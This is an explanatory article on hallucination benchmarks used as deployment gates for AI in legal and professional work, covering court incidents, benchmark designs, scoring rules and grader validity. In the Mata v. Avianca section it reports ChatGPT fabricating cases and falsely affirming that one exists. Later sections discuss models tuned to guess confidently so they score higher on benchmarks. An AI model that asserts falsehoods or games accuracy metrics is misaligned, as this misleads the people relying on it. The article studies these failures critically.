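# Hallucination benchmarks as a test for deploying AI in legal and other professional work

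## What is a hallucination benchmark, and what is a deployment gate?

A hallucination benchmark is a standard test of how often an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes false statements or cites sources that do not support what it has written. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that generate text, or products built on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A deployment gate is a rule, set in advance, that allows a system to be used only if its test results meet a threshold. Law firms, software vendors and AI developers use hallucination benchmarks as deployment gates when they decide whether a system is reliable enough for professional work. Law offers the richest evidence on how well this works, partly because lawyers' mistakes end up in public court records.

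### Mata v. Avianca and the count of court cases

The best-known of those mistakes comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and ChatGPT made them up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

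In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) listed six nonexistent decisions cited in court filings and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He penalized them for bad faith, not for careless research alone, because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the defendant airline and the court reported that they could not find them. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper, but that existing rules give attorneys a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

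Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar incidents worldwide. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, Hicks (2026) reported in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. New cases in Charlotin's database have fallen through 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline.

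These counts of incidents cannot give an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes the database as mainly covering decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. So an error gets in only if somebody noticed it and a judge then wrote about it. Nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed, or how many filings lawyers drafted with AI without incident. A benchmark supplies the missing denominator because it checks every output from a known number of attempts under known conditions.

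### Three kinds of failure

An authority is a legal source, such as a statute or a judgment, that can support a legal proposition. The holding of a judgment is the point of law on which the court decided the case. An authority's force depends on jurisdiction, the territory or court system in which a court's rulings bind. Even a genuine decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, in the south-east of the United States, would not have bound a judge in Manhattan. Lawyers refer to an authority by a citation such as "925 F.3d 1339", which means volume 925, page 1339 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. A pinpoint citation, or pincite, adds the exact page or paragraph of the supporting passage.

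ChatGPT gave Schwartz that citation for a decision named *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When he later asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist". This is a false statement about the world, and it can be exposed by checking the *Federal Reporter*, where the citation leads to an unrelated case.

An output can also be unfaithful to a document the user supplied. Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of a lease that requires sixty days' notice, and the summary gives the period as thirty days. A checker can catch this error using only the lease. But a faithful output can still be false, as when an accurate summary of an out-of-date memo misstates the law.

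A hallucination can also cite a real source that does not support the claim. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited the real decision *In re Rimstat* when discussing how a bankruptcy stay affects time limits. *Rimstat* is about sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the stay. Researchers call a statement grounded if it cites a source that supports it and misgrounded if the cited source does not. A misgrounded statement may be true, but the citation gives the reader no reason to believe it.

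The three failures differ in how hard they are to catch. Hicks notes that a free online lookup exposes an invented case, while finding a misstated one requires reading the case carefully. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common problem in court incidents recorded up to December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. That ranking may reflect what judges and opponents can easily spot as much as what the systems get wrong.

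Definitions of hallucination vary. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) include anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. Other studies count only invented citations. Two error rates are comparable only if they count the same kinds of failure.

### The parts of a benchmark

An experiment at Princeton University shows the usual parts of a benchmark. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tests whether newer models fabricate fewer legal citations. The task, or the work set for the system, was to draft legal documents. The items were 92 prompts written to produce documents like those in which courts had found AI-generated errors.

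A benchmark also needs reference answers and a grader to compare the output with them. Here the reference answers were the real cases recorded in CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database, and Westlaw, a subscription service. A grader can be a human expert or a second language model (a judge model), but the Princeton team used a fixed rule that counted a citation as a hallucination if it matched no real case, or if the case name did not belong to the volume and page. "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" failed the second condition because that volume and page lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The score was the percentage of all generated citations that failed.

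The team ran the prompts through eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, and was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. All eight models are now more than a year old, so the figures are better evidence about how such a test works than about current systems. Liu and colleagues call their score a conservative lower bound. A real case passes their rule even if it does not support the proposition it is cited for, so *Rimstat* would have passed.

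In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) add two easily overlooked parts, the phenomenon the score is supposed to represent and the claim someone makes based on it. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined their phenomenon, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. The definition of hallucination is contested too. A vendor who reports "a hallucination rate of 1%" is making a claim that a buyer cannot evaluate without the definition, the test items and the grading rule.

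### Models, products and agents

The buyer also needs to know whether the benchmark tested a model or a product. A model is the trained network that generates text. A product is the model together with everything around it, which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists as retrieval pipelines, connections to outside tools, prompt templates and guardrails that constrain the output. For example, the Free Law Project offers a connector that lets an AI assistant search CourtListener for real cases. Adding it doesn't change the model but may change the error rate a great deal. A score for the model alone is therefore evidence about only one component of the product the lawyer uses.

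Most legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. Access to real judgments makes the system less likely to invent one, but it can still fetch the wrong judgment or misdescribe the right one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that legal RAG tools do hallucinate, citing tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues.

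An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search and choosing each step based on the last. Liu and colleagues built an agent to check citations and tested it on 1,300 legal excerpts, many of which contained false citations. Running on GPT-5, the agent took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt. It caught 82.8% of the errors overall but only 18.2% of the wrong pincites, in part because page numbers are hard to find in free databases. These results depend on the model, the search tool and the database, so a firm with a Westlaw subscription might get different ones.

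### Deployment gates

Software developers already use automatic gates to decide whether a new version of a program goes live. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a formal definition for AI agents. The gate is a function that takes the verdicts from a set of test scenarios, plus a measure *C* of how much the tests covered, and returns one of three decisions:

- deploy, if the test suite passes and *C* is at least a preset minimum;
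- block, if the suite fails;
- manual review, if the suite is inconclusive or *C* falls below the minimum.

Suppose a law firm requires that 98% of a tool's citations pass and that the test cover every practice area in which its lawyers will use the tool. A tool that scores 99% on a test of only federal appeals meets the required pass rate, but the test doesn't cover the other practice areas, so a person decides whether to deploy it.

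An average can hide a single disastrous output. To prevent this, *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for RAG systems with a fixed list of critical failures, such as a cited source that does not match. Any failure on the list blocks the test case in which it occurs, whatever settings the operator has chosen for other measures. Cases that produced no measurements are marked "not evaluable", so that missing evidence is not mistaken for good evidence.

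The threshold has to be set before the results are known, since anyone who sets it afterwards can pick one that the favoured system meets. But a threshold set in advance can still be the wrong one. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a working gate whose developers set one threshold at 80% after earlier runs of the same system had scored about 92–95%. Such a threshold will detect when the system has got worse, but past performance cannot show whether 80% was good enough for the users.

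### Four decisions that a gate may serve

Rejecting a system takes the least evidence. If a model fabricates a quarter of its citations on ordinary drafting prompts, as GPT-3.5 did, a firm can turn it down without knowing the exact rate in its own practice. The Princeton rule's undercounting of errors hardly matters here, because the errors it misses would strengthen the case for rejection.

Choosing between systems requires a reliable ranking. The absolute hallucination rates can be wrong, as long as they are off by a similar amount for each system. But the error may differ between systems. In the Princeton experiment, GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous landmark cases, while GPT-4o cited more obscure ones that are harder to verify. A test that counts only invented cases could also rank systems in the wrong order, because the model that invents the fewest cases could be the one that most often misdescribes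 real ones.

A firm that permits use with review needs to know which errors the reviewer will catch. *Mata* had a review step. LoDuca read the brief before signing it, but by his own account he was looking for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and he checked none of the authorities. The system's error rate is weak evidence of what reaches the court without evidence about the checking.

Permitting use without review is the most demanding option. It requires a trustworthy estimate of how often each harmful kind of error occurs in actual use, and a judgment about how many such errors are tolerable. This option is barely available for filings in American federal courts, because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the signer to make a reasonable inquiry first. Whether to permit it is a more practical question for other uses, such as a chatbot that answers tenants'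 questions about eviction notices.

### Validity

A benchmark is not simply valid or invalid, because the same score can be ample evidence for one of these decisions and poor evidence for another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes this principle from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that people need to validate the inferences they draw from a test score. Validity in this sense is the degree to which the evidence supports the inference. The Princeton figures are good evidence against using GPT-3.5 to draft briefs, but very weak evidence for letting GPT-4o file briefs that no one has read.

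Psychologists and AI researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. For example, a firm might want to use a drafting tool, with review, for employment cases in state courts, and a vendor might have a tool that scored 1% on the Princeton test.

- Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures what people say it measures; the 1% is a fair measure of invented citations and a poor one of hallucination in general, since it leaves out misgrounded statements.
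- Content validity is the degree to which the items represent all the important aspects of the thing measured; the Princeton score covers case citations, while an employment brief also depends on statutes and on the facts in the record.
- External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, users and conditions; the firm would need evidence that the 1% carries over to its own lawyers, its state's law and the version of the tool it is buying.
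- Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later performance; the firm could examine it by logging the errors its reviewers find over several months and comparing the rate with the vendor's figure.

The boundaries between types of validity are not entirely settled. Messick treated external validity as part of construct validity, while *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) names it separately for clarity. The same paper argues that predictive validity should be every evaluator's first concern. That seems right for a deployment gate, because its purpose is to predict what a system will do once people rely on it.

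External validity is a particular worry in law. Hicks explains that tests built on real litigation mostly cover federal courts because federal filings are in one electronic system, yet the vast majority of American cases are in state courts. There is even less evidence on predictive validity, and the public record does not fully match the test results. Liu and colleagues found a higher fabrication rate in GPT-5.1 than in a GPT-4o model from August 2024, but the number of new court cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, when GPT-5.1 had already been out for months. The difference could be due to newer models, search tools built into the products, lawyers who check more carefully, or a shift towards errors that courts are slower to notice.

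## How are hallucination benchmarks built?

Anyone who builds a hallucination benchmark has to decide where the items come from, what counts as an error, who or what grades the answers, and which total to divide the errors by. The choice of total can change a score greatly. The model that led a major benchmark of factual recall in late 2026 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions, but to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

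### Short questions answered from memory

The simplest design is a quiz. OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). For each question, an annotator wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The annotator then read answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to discard the question unless at least one was wrong. A second annotator answered the remaining questions independently, and OpenAI kept only those where the two annotators' answers agreed.

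A ChatGPT model compares each answer with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Anything that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect, even if the tested model hedges. For example, an answer is incorrect if it names the right goalscorer but adds that a second player may have scored too. The simplest score is the percentage of all questions that the tested model answers correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview did best in the original tests, with 42.7%.

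Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 questions in the original set were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their team at Google cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and dropping questions on which reliable sources disagreed. They also loosened the grading of numbers by adding an acceptable range to the reference answers. Under the old rule, a model that put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. Adding the ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

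Both versions test only what a model remembers. Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools score almost perfectly, so the results are poor evidence about a legal research product that looks things up. Both versions also contain little law. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page lists politics, science and technology, art, and sports as the largest topics and has no separate category for law.

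AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers law, business, health, software engineering and two broad academic domains. A software agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative publications (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The agent also revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers then tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough.

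The test prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the two main scores are:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

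The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more correct than incorrect answers. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which dropped questions that had become too easy or had already been made public. Each model now answers 3,000 private questions once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It gave partial answers or abstained on the other 9%, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%.

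Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That is a share of the questions Carbon failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. On nearly all of those questions, it abstained or gave a partial answer instead of a wrong one. A tiny model called LFM3-1.7B comes third, at 8%, ahead of nearly every frontier model. A model can achieve a rate that low by knowing very little and declining most questions.

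Scores on this test have risen quickly. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had an index above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Models scored on average 2 points lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so easier questions do not explain the rise to 67.

Lawyers rarely need a one-line answer, and a model that can state a fact in isolation may still get it wrong in a longer text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and as parts of more complex queries. The answers often did not match. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in the long answer, and a run of wrong answers made another wrong answer more likely. Scores on short questions are therefore weak evidence of how accurately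 a model will state even the same facts in a memo or brief.

### Summaries checked against a supplied document

Another type of benchmark gives the model a document and tests whether the model adds information that isn't in it. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a leaderboard of this kind since 2023. Each model is instructed to summarise an article using only the information in it. No one has to write reference answers, because the summary is checked against the article.

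Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, compares each summary with its article and gives it a consistency score between 0 and 1. The published hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. Among those, a summary with one invented date counts the same as one that is mostly invented. The test measures whether a summary is faithful to the article, even where the article is wrong, so a model that silently corrects a mistake in the article has broken the instructions.

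Vectara calculates a model's hallucination rate only from the articles it summarises, leaving out any it refuses. A model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarises. Its chart of the 25 best models included only those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

The original leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By late 2025 the best models were scoring close together near the top, so Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Some are up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), and about half are technically complex. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5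 were also above 10%. All of these models are now about a year old or more, but the results are still useful because they show that the models best at reasoning were not the best at sticking to a text.

Vectara sells both the detector and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it has an interest in how large the problem looks. Its researchers have been open about the weaknesses of automatic detection. Tamber, Bao and colleagues write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the limitations of current detectors motivated them to develop another way to measure faithfulness.

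### Long answers split into claims

A summary-level score is the same whether a summary contains one error or twenty. Sewon Min and colleagues addressed this in *FActScore* (2023) by splitting long answers into small claims, which they called atomic facts. They asked models to write biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Suppose a model writes that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was born in Brooklyn in 1933 and joined the US Supreme Court in 1994. The sentence scores 67% because two of its three claims, her place and year of birth, are true, but she joined the court in 1993. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58% on full biographies.

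This score is the share of a model's claims that are supported, so a model can do well by writing two safe sentences, and refusals don't lower its score. Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed the problem of short answers in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) by combining this share with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims. They also replaced Wikipedia with web searches that a language model runs for each claim. *VeriScore* (2024), by Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer, extracts only verifiable claims, because long answers also contain advice and opinion.

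For a legal memo, the choice of reference source would matter a lot, because a true claim missing from the source would count as an error. Wikipedia, for example, covers the lives of famous judges well but the procedural rules of county courts badly.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite also tests long answers, but only in one of its four benchmarks (Google DeepMind, 2025). That benchmark tests whether a long answer stays within a supplied document. Judge models assess the answer as a whole and fail it if it contains a single unsupported claim. The other three benchmarks test memory, the use of search, and answers to questions about images. The suite has 3,513 public examples, plus a private set held by Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns. The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy across the four benchmarks.

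Gemini 3 Pro led the FACTS suite when it launched in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives the model's overall score as 68.8%, with 69.0% for faithfulness to documents and 46.1% for questions about images. A firm that wants a tool to summarise contracts should look at the document score alone, since a model could raise its overall score by getting better at questions about images.

### Developers' measurements on user traffic

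AI developers can test their models on a large sample of what people ask them, which outsiders rarely have. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report released with the model in August 2025, includes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models being tested could browse the web. A grading model, which also had web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major errors.

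OpenAI reported error rates both per claim and per answer. About 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version contained an error, compared with 12.7% for the older o3 model. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's answers and 22% of o3's. The two GPT-5 figures are close only because the per-claim rate includes minor errors and the per-answer rate does not.

OpenAI had people check the grader's judgments of individual claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. In the disagreements OpenAI inspected, the grader tended to be better than the people at finding errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but a 4.5% error rate is small next to a 25% disagreement rate, so the ratio between the two models' error rates is probably more trustworthy than either rate alone.

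These numbers come closer than any leaderboard score to measuring how often the system is wrong in use, which is what a buyer cares about. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test because the conversations are private. The figures also cover ChatGPT's users as a whole, most of whom are not asking legal questions.

### Scoring "I don't know"

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both record abstentions, but how useful that record is depends on how the score treats them. Suppose a law firm asks two systems the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right, but one guesses whenever it is unsure and the other usually abstains. A score that counts only correct answers would rate them equally, even though the one that guesses gives more wrong answers.

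| | Guessing system | Abstaining system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 40% | 14% |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 9 | −300 | −30 |

Accuracy gives a tie, although one system has produced four times as many false answers. The abstaining system wins on every other measure.

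Suppose its developer tries to break the tie by making it guess on the 30 questions it had skipped. It gets 6 right by luck, which raises its accuracy to 66% and puts it in first place, but it also gives 24 more wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, its score would have fallen from 50 to 32.

The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking of real models. In tests by Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 97% of the questions and got 34.4% of the full set right, while Claude Opus 4 answered only 35.5% and got 19.2% right. GPT-4o was far ahead on overall accuracy, but Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-4o scores about −28 per hundred questions and Opus 4 about +3.

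The size of the penalty also affects which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest accuracy of all, beats Opus 4 if the benchmark deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, but loses to it if the penalty is more than about 1.3 points. Statistics can't settle which penalty is right, because that depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, which will differ between a lawyer brainstorming arguments and one about to file a brief.

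The penalty also determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns nothing, a model with probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points from answering. That is positive only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, as in the Omniscience Index, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, a low threshold for a legal citation. Raising the threshold to 90% requires a penalty of 9. Wei and colleagues considered that penalty for SimpleQA, and none of the models they tested would have scored above zero.

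Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Although the second percentage rewards caution, the F-score still encourages guessing, because an extra guess raises it whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 35% gains from any guess with better than a 17.5% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai of OpenAI with pointing out this flaw.

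Kalai, working with Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, developed the point into a general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). First, a model trained to imitate text will make some errors even if the text is flawless, because some facts follow no pattern that it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model's expected error rate on birthdays is at least about a fifth. Second, later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose between versions using benchmarks that give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that doesn't.

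Kalai and colleagues do not think that more hallucination benchmarks will fix this, because accuracy tests will outnumber them. They want the mainstream tests to change. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 3 points at a threshold of 75%. Because the model would be given these rules, the test could show whether it became more cautious as the penalty rose.

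The mathematics of the second stage is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much hallucination in actual products the second stage explains. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all faced the same accuracy-based leaderboards in 2025, yet Claude Opus 4 declined almost two-thirds of the SimpleQA Verified questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 1%. So developers had considerable freedom to resist the incentive to guess.

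Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a commercial objection in *The Conversation* in 2025, arguing that people like confident answers and would abandon a chatbot that often said it did not know. Xing accepted that the economics are different where errors are expensive. That is surely true of legal work, which suggests that a law firm should not rely on a consumer product's default settings to decide when the system answers and when it admits uncertainty.

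Penalties for wrong answers can favor systems that rarely answer. A system that never answers anything scores zero on the Omniscience Index, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have put it fourth out of the 36 models they tested. Errors per attempted answer can be even more misleading, since a system that answers one easy question and declines 99 has a perfect record. Anyone who uses either measure to decide whether to deploy a system also needs to set a minimum number of questions it must answer correctly.

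### How the choice of items sets the score

The choice of questions can affect a benchmark's result as much as the scoring rule. Suppose the lawyers at a firm ask a research tool 10,000 questions in a year and it gets 300, or 3%, wrong. A benchmark builder who draws questions at random from that year's log will find an error rate of about 3%, while one who keeps all 300 failures and adds 300 of the successes will find a rate of 50% for the same tool, without either having made a mistake.

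Most of the benchmarks above are closer to the 50% case. The builders of SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience tried their questions on models to make sure the final set was hard. The memory test in FACTS started from questions that reflected the interests of many users, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* explains that the developers then kept only those that remained challenging for models, so the test's results don't show how often models fail on popular questions in general.

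SimpleQA Verified shows the effect of filtering on its own. Near the end of the process, Haas and colleagues had 1,073 clean questions, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 58.4%. They then removed 73 questions, discarding ones that all the leading models had answered correctly, and the same model's score fell to 55.6%. They had good reason to do this, because questions that every model gets right don't help to rank the models.

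Filtering can also favour some models over others. Questions kept because GPT-4 got them wrong are hard for GPT-4 by design, but another model with different gaps in its knowledge might find them easy. Wei and colleagues checked for this bias by testing Anthropic's Claude models on SimpleQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, less than GPT-4o, so the questions were evidently not hard for OpenAI's models alone. There could still be a smaller bias, which could matter when two systems have similar scores.

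Some builders choose hard items by judgment, without running any model first. Vectara chose half of its new articles for their complexity, and Liu and colleagues modelled their drafting prompts on court filings that had gone wrong. These tests focus on situations where errors are likely or harmful. They can reveal a weakness that a random sample of the same size would probably miss, and they work well for rejecting a system or comparing two. But their error rates depend on how many hard cases the builder included. The same is true of tests for citation checkers in which researchers plant the false citations themselves.

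A system may make errors more often in ordinary use than on a hard test, because questions can be hard in different ways. SimpleQA is hard because its facts are obscure, whereas a legal question can be hard because two appeal courts disagree or because a statute changed last month. A system that handles obscure facts well could still do badly on such legal questions.

Only a random sample of real use can directly estimate how common errors are, and the estimate applies only to that use. OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT traffic provide such an estimate for ChatGPT. A law firm could do the same on a smaller scale by drawing queries at random from its own logs and having lawyers check the answers. The sample would still miss the kinds of question the tool has failed before, because lawyers stop asking them.

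The firm can still sample risky work more heavily, as long as it records how it chose the sample. Suppose immigration questions make up 10% of its queries, but it takes half of its sample from them because mistakes there could get a client deported. The lawyers find errors in 20% of the immigration answers and 2% of the rest. The raw error rate in the sample is 11%. Weighting each group by its share of actual queries gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. The public can't make this correction for SimpleQA, because its questions weren't sampled from anyone's queries.

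## How do we know that the labels and graders are right?

Every error rate in a benchmark depends on an expert, a fixed rule or a judge model to decide which answers were wrong, and any of these can be mistaken. Benchmark builders look for mistakes by having two people label the same outputs, auditing the labels and comparing the results with other measures. If they know how often a grader errs, they can sometimes correct the score.

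### Expert answers and Cohen's kappa

Labels are easiest to trust where an official answer already exists. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models on questions about statutes and pairs each question with an official answer and the relevant legal documents. Two of its authors could therefore grade the output reliably without special legal training.

Most benchmark builders have to produce their own reference material. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had a language model draft 160 questions and a practising doctor review them. The doctor corrected 40. Only one doctor took part, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed.

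Independent double labelling measures that disagreement. Two people label the same outputs without seeing each other's labels, and the builder counts how often they agree. But two people who each call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each person had assigned labels at random while using each label as many times as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

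Suppose two lawyers each mark 10 of 100 answers as hallucinated, but only 5 answers are marked by both. They agree on 90 answers (the 5 they both marked and the 85 they both passed). Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is "moderate" on a widely used scale. If each lawyer had marked half the answers as hallucinated, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so kappas from tests with very different error rates are hard to compare.

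Assessors tend to agree more on concrete questions. In *FACTUM* (2026), agreement was 0.71 between two assessors who judged whether sources supported a model's claims, and it was 0.77 in Varun Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), agreement among legal experts who assessed simulated mediations was 0.61 on the risk of litigation but only 0.34 on satisfaction. A benchmark's labels will probably be noisier if assessors have to judge whether a memo is "sound" than if they have to check whether page 12 contains a quotation.

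A high kappa shows that the labellers agree with each other, but they can still be wrong. Two lawyers who learned the same outdated rule, for example, will mislabel the same answers.

### What audits of labels find

An audit can find errors that the first labellers missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 1,650 examples from the DeFacto dataset. The researchers corrected the labels by hand, then had a language model suggest further errors and reviewed each suggestion. This second step raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Under the old labels, a detector would have lost points for finding one of the missing errors.

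Masimov and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which the checker flagged claims that were not hallucinations. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the cardiology questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and checked them against passages from the guidelines. The team then audited all 606 claims that the checker had flagged as false. Only 284 were hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guidelines. Counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would have about doubled the number detected. The claims that followed a different edition are similar to legal answers that follow a statute as it stood before an amendment.

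The doctor also reviewed 100 of the claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. After weighting, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The checker had accepted 14,274 claims, so Masimov and colleagues project that it missed about 450 errors (range 95 to 963), more than the 284 it caught. An audit of only the flagged answers would not have found these missed errors.

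### How often builders validate their benchmarks

To find out how common such checks are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and used a keyword search to narrow them to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, first tested on 50 papers that people had labelled, screened out most of these. The expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

Only about 41% of these papers gave a widely agreed definition of what they were measuring. About 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design captured what users want. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% have no direct way to tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

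The review's own labels are somewhat noisy. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but no plausible amount of noise would turn 16% into a majority.

About 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others on similar subjects. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same way, but hallucination tests do not always do so. Gemini 3 Pro led the FACTS suite at its launch, but did far worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on Vectara's summarization test. One of the tests may be faulty, or they may measure different things.

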